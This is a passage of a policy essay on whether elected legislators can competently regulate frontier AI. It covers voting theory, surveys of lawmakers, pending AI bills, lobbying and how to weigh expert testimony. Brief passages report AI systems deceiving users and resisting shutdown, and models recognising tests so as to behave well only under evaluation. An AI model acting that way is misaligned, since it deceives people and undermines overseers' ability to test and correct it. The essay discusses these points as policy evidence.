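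Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute sees an advantage in slowness. In *Discussing AI Policy with House Rep. Begich* (2026), he writes that only a handful of members of Congress have tech experience, but that Congress has held dozens, if not hundreds, of AI hearings since 2023, and that good policy takes time. Obernolte, presenting a draft national framework in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Congress "can't afford to wait". They could both be right about different decisions. A rule about chatbots in schools can probably wait another year, but a rule that requires waiting is of little use if it passes after the models have built their successors.

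Landa and Pevnick argue that well-designed elections can make legislators more competent than the people who choose them. Holding office gives a person reasons and opportunities to learn that an ordinary voter lacks, and repeated elections let voters keep those who do the job well. They admit that many real democracies fall short of this. Electing people for their competence is likely to have only a small effect on AI policy, since few people vote for a candidate because she understands machine learning. Learning in office seems more promising, and surveys can measure how much legislators have learned.

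### Whether the people who know more should rule

Brennan gives the best-known defence of the idea that people without the needed knowledge should not decide. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway, one that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and one that convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that defendants would have no duty to accept these verdicts, even if they were correct. He derives a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made by incompetent or unreasonable people. He applies this principle to police officers, judges, politicians and finally voters.

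Brennan therefore favours epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge. *Return of the Philosopher King*, an extract from a draft of his book *Against Democracy* published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, lists several forms. A state could limit the vote to people who pass a test, or give extra votes to the better informed, as John Stuart Mill proposed. It could also choose voters by lot and train them, or let a qualified body veto laws but not pass them. The veto is the easiest to imagine for AI, where a council of specialists could strike down bad laws.

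Estlund denies that knowing better makes anyone the boss, and in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006) he calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy". If knowing best were enough to justify ruling, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else as long as their beliefs were correct. The reasoning is no better when applied to economists, or presumably to AI researchers.

Brennan agrees that expertise alone gives no right to rule. He claims only that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others, just as one could refuse an incompetent surgeon without having a better one in mind. But a patient who refuses surgery can go without it, whereas someone will decide how soon to use a new AI model whatever parliament does. If legislators withdraw, the developers decide, and one can ask what gives them the right to.

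A second objection in Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003) is that educated people may share features, such as class or racial prejudice, that cancel out any improvement education makes to their judgement. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and may own shares in those companies. They may be right about the waiting rule, but a citizen could reasonably doubt it. Mulligan replies that Estlund's standard of acceptability would rule out every plausible arrangement, including democracy. If so, Estlund has not shown that democracy is better, but it does not follow that experts should decide about AI.

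Brennan's jury example also suggests how legislators could qualify as competent. His ignorant jurors were at fault because they paid no attention. Jurors can reach a competent verdict by listening to pathologists for the prosecution and perhaps the defence, without being able to do a pathologist's job. By the same standard, a legislator could decide competently on the waiting rule after studying the evidence, but not by voting out of party loyalty without reading it.

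### What 101 votes can do

A parliament decides by voting, and a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a proof of this in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a 90-day wait would reduce accidents. The proof requires that each voter has the same chance of being right and that their votes are independent.

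Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 voters the majority is right whenever at least 51 are:

$$P=\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{101-k}$$

For p = 0.6 this comes to about 98 per cent. On average about 61 members vote correctly, and the number typically varies by about five, so it rarely falls to 50. For p = 0.4 the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, and the parliament would do much better by tossing a coin. Members who merely guess are right half the time, so for p to fall to 0.4 something would have to mislead them.

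Independence is the assumption that parliaments are most likely to violate. Suppose all 101 members rely on the same briefing, which is sound three times out of four. Each member has a 70 per cent chance of being right when the briefing is sound and a 30 per cent chance when it is misleading, so each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6). But the majority is almost always right when the briefing is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right only about 75 per cent of the time.

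Adding members would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a group grows, its risk of a wrong majority approaches the probability that a shared influence has pushed its members' accuracy below one half. In the example that probability is 25 per cent. The paper also uses the variation in a group's vote share to estimate how many independent voters the group is equivalent to. For a group of n members the estimate is n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between any two members' votes. In the example γ is 0.125, so the 101 members are equivalent to about seven and a half independent voters, and ten thousand members would be equivalent to just under eight. Party discipline can be worse, because if two party leaders decide how everyone votes, the parliament contains only two judgements, however many members it has.

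The theorem doesn't favour legislators over experts either. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that supporters of expert rule can apply it to a group made up only of experts. Nine independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. Adding less able voters can make the majority less accurate at first, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes. If one of those experts voted with two people who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

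The same paper on AI alignment stresses that the theorem assumes the question has a correct answer. It could apply to whether a delay reduces accidents. It is harder to apply to how much medical progress a country should give up for safety, because that question may have no correct answer.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in 2004 that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. Landemore made this claim central to her case for democracy. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023), a critique, includes a small example that illustrates the idea. It can be put in terms of four drafts of a law, A to D, with values of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, but gets stuck at B. Ben can improve B to C, but gets stuck at A and C. Working alone, Ann does better on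 average than Ben. But if the group starts from A, two copies of Ann stop at B, while Ann and Ben together reach D.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated, because it needs the condition that no two options have the same value, and trivial once that condition is added. Hong and Page assume that nobody working alone always finds the best option, that someone in the collection can improve on anything short of the best, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. It follows directly that the whole collection beats any number of copies of its best member. The theorem also involves choosing the same solver more than once, for example to draw fifty solvers from a pool of six distinct ones, which is possible with algorithms but not with job applicants or legislators.

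Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which each solver used a set of three step lengths to search 2,000 positions for the highest value. A random group of ten solvers beat a group of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but groups she picked for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group. She attributes the random groups' success to randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), a defence of Hong and Page, dismisses her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. If randomness explains the result, the simulation would favour people chosen by lot over elected ones, though it did not involve people.

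The usefulness of diversity seems to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making* cites earlier research finding that diversity matters more for estimating quantities, and ability for hard technical or mathematical problems. A mixed parliament may therefore contribute something to a forecast of job losses, but much less to a search for hidden flaws in a model. Romaniega also notes that Hong and Page's solvers all agree on which option is better. In a dispute over the waiting rule, a member who puts patients first and one who puts safety first would each think the other's improvements made things worse.

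### Who would do better

Company heads, experts, citizens chosen by lot and AI systems all lack some of the four competences too. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Decision-maker | Understanding the technology | Choosing between ends | Judging advisers | Writing and overseeing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives | Mostly weak | Voters can dismiss them | Long practice, but lobbyists reach them easily | Strong: this is their job |
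| Company heads | Strong, with expert staff | Answer mainly to owners and customers | Good on engineering, with less reason to heed critics | Would oversee themselves |
| Experts | Strong in their own field | No special standing | Good in their field, laypeople outside it | Some experience, mostly in agencies |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Weak at first, with time to study one question | Reflect many kinds of life, but nobody can dismiss them | Can question witnesses at length | Little experience, and they usually disband |
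| AI systems | Potentially the strongest | Depends on whose values developers train into them | Can compare a great deal of evidence, but share errors | Can draft, but voters cannot dismiss them |

Relying on markets, as Wandt prefers, does not avoid the problem of ignorance. Estlund points out in Cato Unbound's *Knowing and Ruling* (2006) that voters and market actors are the same people. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, argues that consumers, workers, managers and owners also lack much information and rely on cues from others. He argues that democracies have generally done much better than self-described epistocracies, with fewer famines and better protection of human rights. He also cites the historian Gavin Wright, who found that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 improved the economic position of Black and poor white people in the American South. This is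 good evidence that people who would do badly on a political quiz can use votes to advance their interests. It is weaker evidence about a risk like losing control of an AI system, where a democracy might not get a second chance.

Experts have the clearest advantage in understanding the technology, but that advantage applies to less of the decision than it seems to. A safety researcher on a panel about the waiting rule will also hear claims about drug trials, foreign competition and criminal penalties, on which she is a layperson. Citizens chosen by lot would know less than she does at first, but they would have weeks to spend on a question that a legislator might study for an afternoon.

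AI systems might come to understand the technology better than any human adviser, and a legislator could use them to check what a company's scientist tells her. But giving them the vote would require someone to decide which values they should apply, which is again a choice between ends. Using many of them would also add less reliability than one might expect. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) used Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and a set of test conversations to measure how closely models resemble one another. The correlation was substantially higher within a family of models than between families. A panel of 101 versions of the same model might therefore be only as reliable as a few independent voters, and its builder would probably be one of the companies that the waiting rule restrains.

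## What legislators know about AI and what they have done

Whether elected representatives know too little about AI, and whether they can learn in time, are partly questions of fact. Most of the evidence is self-reported by representatives.

Researchers surveyed 524 local elected officials in the United States in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Of these officials, 52 per cent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 per cent felt adequately informed. They opposed a universal basic income by 58 per cent to 24. These figures are now mostly out of date because AI has advanced so far since then, and local officials have little say over frontier developers. Opposition to a basic income isn't evidence of ignorance, since an official could know a great deal about AI and still believe that people should work for their income.

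YouGov put a similar question to 108 British MPs in May 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which a network of AI policy professionals commissioned, reports that 23 per cent felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 63 per cent did not expect AI's effects to be fairly distributed, and 9 per cent did. So at least 40 per cent of MPs did not expect a fair distribution and also did not feel that they understood AI's implications. These answers are compatible, since people can form a reasonable view of who gains from a new technology by looking at who gained from earlier ones.

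Newer surveys focus more on legislators' use of AI than on their understanding of it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 of Ohio's 132 state legislators answered in March 2026. Most used AI in their legislative work, but 38 per cent were undecided about whether the government should use it more. Fewer were undecided about who should regulate it, and opinion on that split by party. Seventy-three per cent of Democrats wanted federal regulation, against 28 per cent of Republicans, who leaned towards state regulation. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so a few different answers would have changed them a lot.

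In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, reported in *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026), 27 per cent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. That puts AI about level with experts and web searches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that members of Congress and their aides also use chatbots to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, with little oversight. Chatbots probably help small offices get through more work. But they come from a handful of companies, most of which the pending bills would regulate, and offices that consult the same few models may share the same mistakes.

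All these answers are self-reports, and a legislator who admits to being confused may understand the problem better than one who feels well informed. New members also get little preparation for any subject. In YouGov's *Civic Future MP polling* (2025), 55 per cent of 108 British MPs said that newly elected colleagues receive too little training, and 32 per cent said they receive enough. Asked what training new members would value most, 76 per cent chose running an office and handling constituents' problems, from a list that did not include technology.

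### Teaching parliamentarians about superintelligence

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has been briefing legislators in Britain on AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that Leticia García Martínez gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to staff. About 42 per cent of the sample were MPs, 35 per cent were members of the House of Lords, and the others sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

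She reports that they were very surprised to learn that AI systems sometimes deceive their users or resist being shut down without being programmed to. This basic fact about modern AI matters for the law, because a ban on building deceptive systems would miss deception that nobody built in. García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who in 2025 met a member of Congress who didn't know that people cannot simply read how a language model reaches its answers. An official in another member's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

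García Martínez blames a shortage of time more than of ability. British parliamentarians often have two to five staff, who must cover everything that goes through Parliament as well as constituents' problems. She noticed little difference between parties in meetings. A parliamentarian's background in computer science, or experience with problems that need many actors to cooperate, such as climate change, made more difference.

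By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and cites the risk of extinction. MPs and staff had initially told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

The evidence is clearly biased, because ControlAI chose its message before it began and met only people who agreed to a meeting. The 59 or so MPs are about 9 per cent of the House of Commons. In a later assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author count 125 signatories by May 2026 and estimate that nearly half of those who had not already backed the statement signed it after a meeting. Both disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

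Even if the figure is exactly right, it may mean either that legislators learn quickly when someone explains a problem to them or that they are easy to persuade, in which case a company's lobbyist with the opposite message might do equally well. A signature shows agreement but not whether the signatory could answer a good objection. A more informative test would have a campaigner and a company scientist brief the same legislators, then check whether the legislators could identify the weak arguments on each side.

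### How politicians judge

Information is of limited use to someone who reasons badly about it. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel decision problems like those psychologists use to reveal errors of judgement, and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to these errors as the citizens. They were more inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action because they had already invested in it, and to stay with a policy if the problem described it as the existing one. The wording of a problem also strongly affected which risks they would take.

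A legislator with these habits might keep a 60-day wait between AI models only because it was already law. She might accept a model that testers called 99 per cent safe and reject one they said had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The politicians in the study answered alone, though, without the staff, colleagues and opponents who might catch such mistakes in a real committee. The results count against the idea that elections select better reasoners, but they do not show that company heads or AI researchers would do better, because the study did not test them.

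Representatives are also supposed to know what their voters want, which matters most when a decision is about ends. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, used surveys of 3,765 American state-level politicians from 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies, probably because Republican citizens contacted legislators more often. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, found that senior congressional aides also misjudge constituents' opinions, and that aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted perceptions. If AI companies do most of the talking about AI, legislators and their aides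 could easily misjudge what constituents think about it too.

On AI, British MPs seem closer to the public than these studies would suggest. For Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), pollsters asked 102 MPs early in the year which argument against wider use of AI would most persuade MPs. They also asked 2,004 members of the public to name AI's most important drawback. The three most common answers were the same:

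| Argument against AI | MPs, per cent | Public, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31 | 22 |
| Unpredictable harms | 29 | 24 |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17 | 15 |

The MPs were guessing about their colleagues, not voters, so this is only indirect evidence that they know what the public thinks. Technology professionals did much worse. Fewer than 2 per cent of the 502 could identify more than half of the arguments that the public or MPs found most compelling, and senior ones struggled more. Teneo sells communications advice to companies, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Still, the result counts against leaving the choice between safety and speed to the people who build AI.

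### What legislatures have passed

*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that American state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by June, across 48 states, or about 28 per state. Most bills in any legislature fail, so the number is a better measure of legislators' interest than of their achievement. An analysis of the 2025 bills, summarised by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found that the largest group, a fifth of them, dealt with public bodies' own use of AI. States then tended to regulate harms that are easy to see and police.

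Only a few states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. *United States*, a November 2026 overview by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, describes laws in three of them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws mostly require companies to disclose their precautions but let the companies decide what precautions to take.

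Congress has done less. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, none of the four main federal proposals on frontier AI had become law. Three of them, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026), would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the fourth is a ban.

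| Proposal | Sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A licence that developers must obtain before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
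| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a regulator is running |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three regulatory bills, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal.)

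The bill to ban superintelligence shows how hard drafting can be. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarize the bill as covering any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Superintelligence usually means something much stronger. Models on sale in December 2026 arguably meet the bill's definition already, so a ban on a future danger could also outlaw current products. A good drafter who knows little about AI might notice this problem even if members who understand AI quite well missed it.

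In Britain, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is likewise only a proposal. In March 2026 MPs from three parties tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe, large-scale harm. According to lgonza, the House of Commons had not considered it as of May.

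The European Parliament is the main example of a legislature that did legislate on AI. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the text, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to cover generative models. The Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

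Few of those 523 members could have explained how a language model works. A small number negotiated the details with staff and national governments, and the rest relied on their parties and committees, much as members of Congress do with Medicare. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it lets the Commission change that threshold as technology advances. Independent experts later drafted a code of practice detailing the obligations. This shows that a largely non-technical parliament can write a technical law and revise it midway. It is harder to say whether the law is good, because the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026.

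### Vetoes, lobbying and ignorance

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 and will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In an exit poll that the law firm Crowell & Moring cites in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of the electricity and water they use, so the result is weak evidence that voters want any particular safety law.

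Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains why even this majority may not be enough. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome the filibuster, a rule that lets a minority block them. Democrats would need four Republican senators, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible, or they could abolish the filibuster. But the president could still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

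Trump has shown little sympathy for binding rules. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), he has encouraged "self-policing" and bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. In September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord whose measures, such as internal and external safety audits, are voluntary. His administration has since put some pressure on frontier developers by setting them a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

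More AI expertise in Congress would not remove party conflict or the president's power to veto a bill. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan but has not joined her revised version, which would override only state laws weaker than itself. Their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would have overridden so many state laws. People can agree about what AI does and still disagree about whether California or Congress should regulate it. Some incoming committee chairs have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI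 because it would take work away from them.

Comparing legislatures gives a rough idea of how much each cause matters. State legislators probably know no more about AI than members of Congress do, and many have fewer staff. Yet California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws, and in all three one party controlled both chambers and the governor's office. Even so, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In the EU, no president could veto the AI Act, although national governments had to agree to it.

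Britain doesn't fit this explanation. Its government has had a large majority since 2024 and faces neither a filibuster nor a presidential veto. It promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models but had not delivered it by spring 2026. Ignorance among ordinary MPs is also an unlikely cause, because ministers decide which bills the government introduces. Ministers' own priorities are a more likely cause, and perhaps also whom they meet. lgonza's assessment uses official disclosures to count 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025. In the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but at that ratio they would have had few chances to hear a company's claims challenged.

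Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million together, according to Transformer. Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects other than AI, and the figures do not measure how much influence the spending had. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors also mobilised up to $200 million to defeat candidates they thought insufficiently supportive of AI, but voters still chose a Congress more inclined to regulate it. In October, Anthropic was also circulating its own draft AI bill among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

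Lobbying and ignorance reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each is to blame. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and company briefings now fill part of the gap. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that aides often come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". An aide in that position may well accept a finished draft from a company, because the office lacks the knowledge and time to write its own.

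So the veto and the 60-vote rule are probably the main reasons there is no federal law on frontier AI, while legislators' ignorance has more effect on what such a law would contain. Wiblin guesses that another AI incident, at least as shocking as those that have already stirred Congress, could produce the two-thirds majorities that are now missing. He also expects that the typical legislator in the negotiations would then know much less about AI than those working on it today, and that the public might welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. Congress might then take only days to pass a ban that its members had barely read, with a definition of superintelligence loose enough to cover an office assistant.

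## What expert advice can settle and how legislators can judge it

A member of Congress with a few days to vote on a ban on superintelligence would need help understanding the bill. An engineer could tell her whether its definition covers an AI office assistant already on sale. An economist could estimate, with less certainty, how much investment the ban would stop. Experts could explain why a future model might or might not escape human control, but their estimates of how likely that is would vary very widely. They would have no better claim than her voters to say whether a faster cure for cancer is worth a 1 per cent risk of disaster.

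Experts rarely say when they have moved from reporting facts to stating preferences. Legislators need a way to notice this, and a way to choose between experts who disagree about the facts.

### Laying out options and arguing for one

The political scientist Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles that experts can take. Pure scientists, if they exist, do research and stay out of policy. Science arbiters answer a decision-maker's factual questions. Issue advocates try to narrow the choice, often to a single option. Honest brokers try to clarify the options or add new ones, and leave the decision-maker to choose.

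Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model may help build its successor. An issue advocate might tell a committee to adopt the 90-day version. An honest broker would describe how a 60-day wait, a 90-day wait, a wait that lasts until testers are satisfied, and no rule would each probably affect medical research and the risk of accidents.

Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to "stealth issue advocates", who hide a preference behind science. A witness who told the committee that science requires 90 days would be one, because the right length depends partly on how much delay to new drugs a country will accept. Pielke also thinks that one person can rarely be an honest broker on a contested subject, since everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He would give the job to committees with good connections to policymakers.

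Congress already gets some advice of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) is a short briefing on how the wealth from AI might reach the rest of society, including through partial public ownership of AI companies. The Service's staff work for Congress, and by policy they make no recommendations.

*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an article from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), objects that all analysis serves some interests and values and not others. It favors the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of the "thoughtful partisan", an analyst who admits to having a side but tries to help people solve a shared problem instead of narrowing their choices.

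Even a fair list of options depends on the question that produced it. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a framework for comparing American AI with other countries', partly to help analysts develop options for making the United States more competitive. Even if analysts described every such option fairly, the list would probably not include a treaty with China to slow AI development. A legislator can partly correct for this by asking a body with a different brief which options it would add.

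### Choosing between experts who disagree

Suppose a company's scientist tells a committee that 60 days is plenty and an independent scientist wants a year. The legislators don't know enough about AI to settle this themselves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice in this position can have good reasons to trust one expert over another. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replies that a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds to think those reasons are good.

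He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policymakers, suggests almost the same five checks. It describes them as ways to decide whom to believe when one cannot judge the claims directly.

Forecasts about AI are a hard test for these checks. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, which means nearly the same thing, the date was 2116, almost seventy years later.

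**Arguments.** Much of what an expert says is "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check it. Goldman thinks novices can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, this is some evidence that the first knows more. In the hearing, a legislator could ask how 60 days of testing would catch a model that behaves well only during tests. This is a fair question because the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests. If the company's scientist has no answer, her case is weaker. Speed and polish count for much less, because a company can pay to coach its witnesses.

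**Agreement.** A legislator may be inclined to side with the larger group. Goldman shows when that is a mistake. Let H be the claim that AI will do most office work within five years, and let X(H) and Y(H) mean that experts X and Y believe it. The strength of their joint testimony is

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H),\neg H)}$$

The first fraction measures how much more likely X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. The second measures the same for Y, given that X believes it.

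Suppose a legislator thinks H is as likely as not, and that X would believe H 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent if it were false. X's belief is twice as likely if H is true, so X's testimony raises her odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If Y simply repeats whatever X thinks, Y's agreement is equally likely whether H is true or false, so her estimate should stay at 67 per cent, however many more such followers testify. Y might instead consult X but check the reasoning, and so agree 90 per cent of the time when X is right and 60 per cent when X is wrong. Y's agreement would then raise her odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

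Many people who expect rapid progress in AI work for the same few companies and cite the same measurements, while many who expect slow progress rely on the same history of earlier technologies. A hundred signatures on either side may therefore represent only a few independent opinions. Goldman notes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

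**Credentials.** Goldman treats a degree or prize as another form of agreement, since the people who award it vouch for the holder. Prizes do not help much here. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun has long dismissed the idea. The award also recognised their research rather than their skill at forecasting.

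**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may be because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to work.

An AI company attracts investors by predicting rapid progress and avoids regulation by predicting few accidents, so legislators have most reason to discount its forecasts of powerful AI with little danger. An employee's warning that the company's product could kill people deserves more weight, though some critics think such warnings also advertise the product. Critics outside the companies have interests too, since safety researchers need grants and a professor may have spent years telling the public that AI is overrated. Goldman adds that outsiders have particular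 trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the most useful check for novices. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can judge it now, but anyone there on the day could check it by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows the subject.

Some forecasts about AI can be checked within a year. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Starting from a two-hour task, doubling every four months gives 16 hours after one year and 128 after two, while doubling every seven months gives fewer than 7 hours after one year and about 21 after two. A committee could ask each witness to predict the task length a year ahead, then invite them back to compare their predictions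 with the result.

An expert who is right about one kind of question may be wrong about another. In 2016 Hinton, who had been right about neural networks when most of his field was not, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon do better. Radiologists still have jobs, and the UN panel notes that they use AI to find breast cancer earlier. So a witness who has predicted AI's abilities well may still be wrong about what will happen to clerks. No expert has a track record of estimating the chance that a superintelligent system escapes control, and such a record would come too late to be useful.

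Applying these checks also takes some expertise, for example to tell a real rebuttal from a confident change of subject. A legislature can employ people to do this.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A technology assessment office is a non-partisan office that explains to a legislature what a technology can do and what the policy options are. The best-known one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), grew out of a 1963 complaint by Senator Edward Bartlett that congressional committees too often took advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money. Congress created the OTA in 1972.

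As the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains, a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the OTA's policies. Congressional committee chairs, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request a study. Staff and contractors gathered evidence and outside opinions and described the options without recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports, papers and case studies. At the end it cost $22 million a year, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's money.

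Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when a new Republican majority wanted smaller government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said that the OTA had done good work but that other agencies could do the same. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving "largely symbolic". An older complaint was that a full study could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress had sometimes already voted. Some Republicans also thought the office served the Democrats, who had controlled the House from the OTA's founding until 1995.

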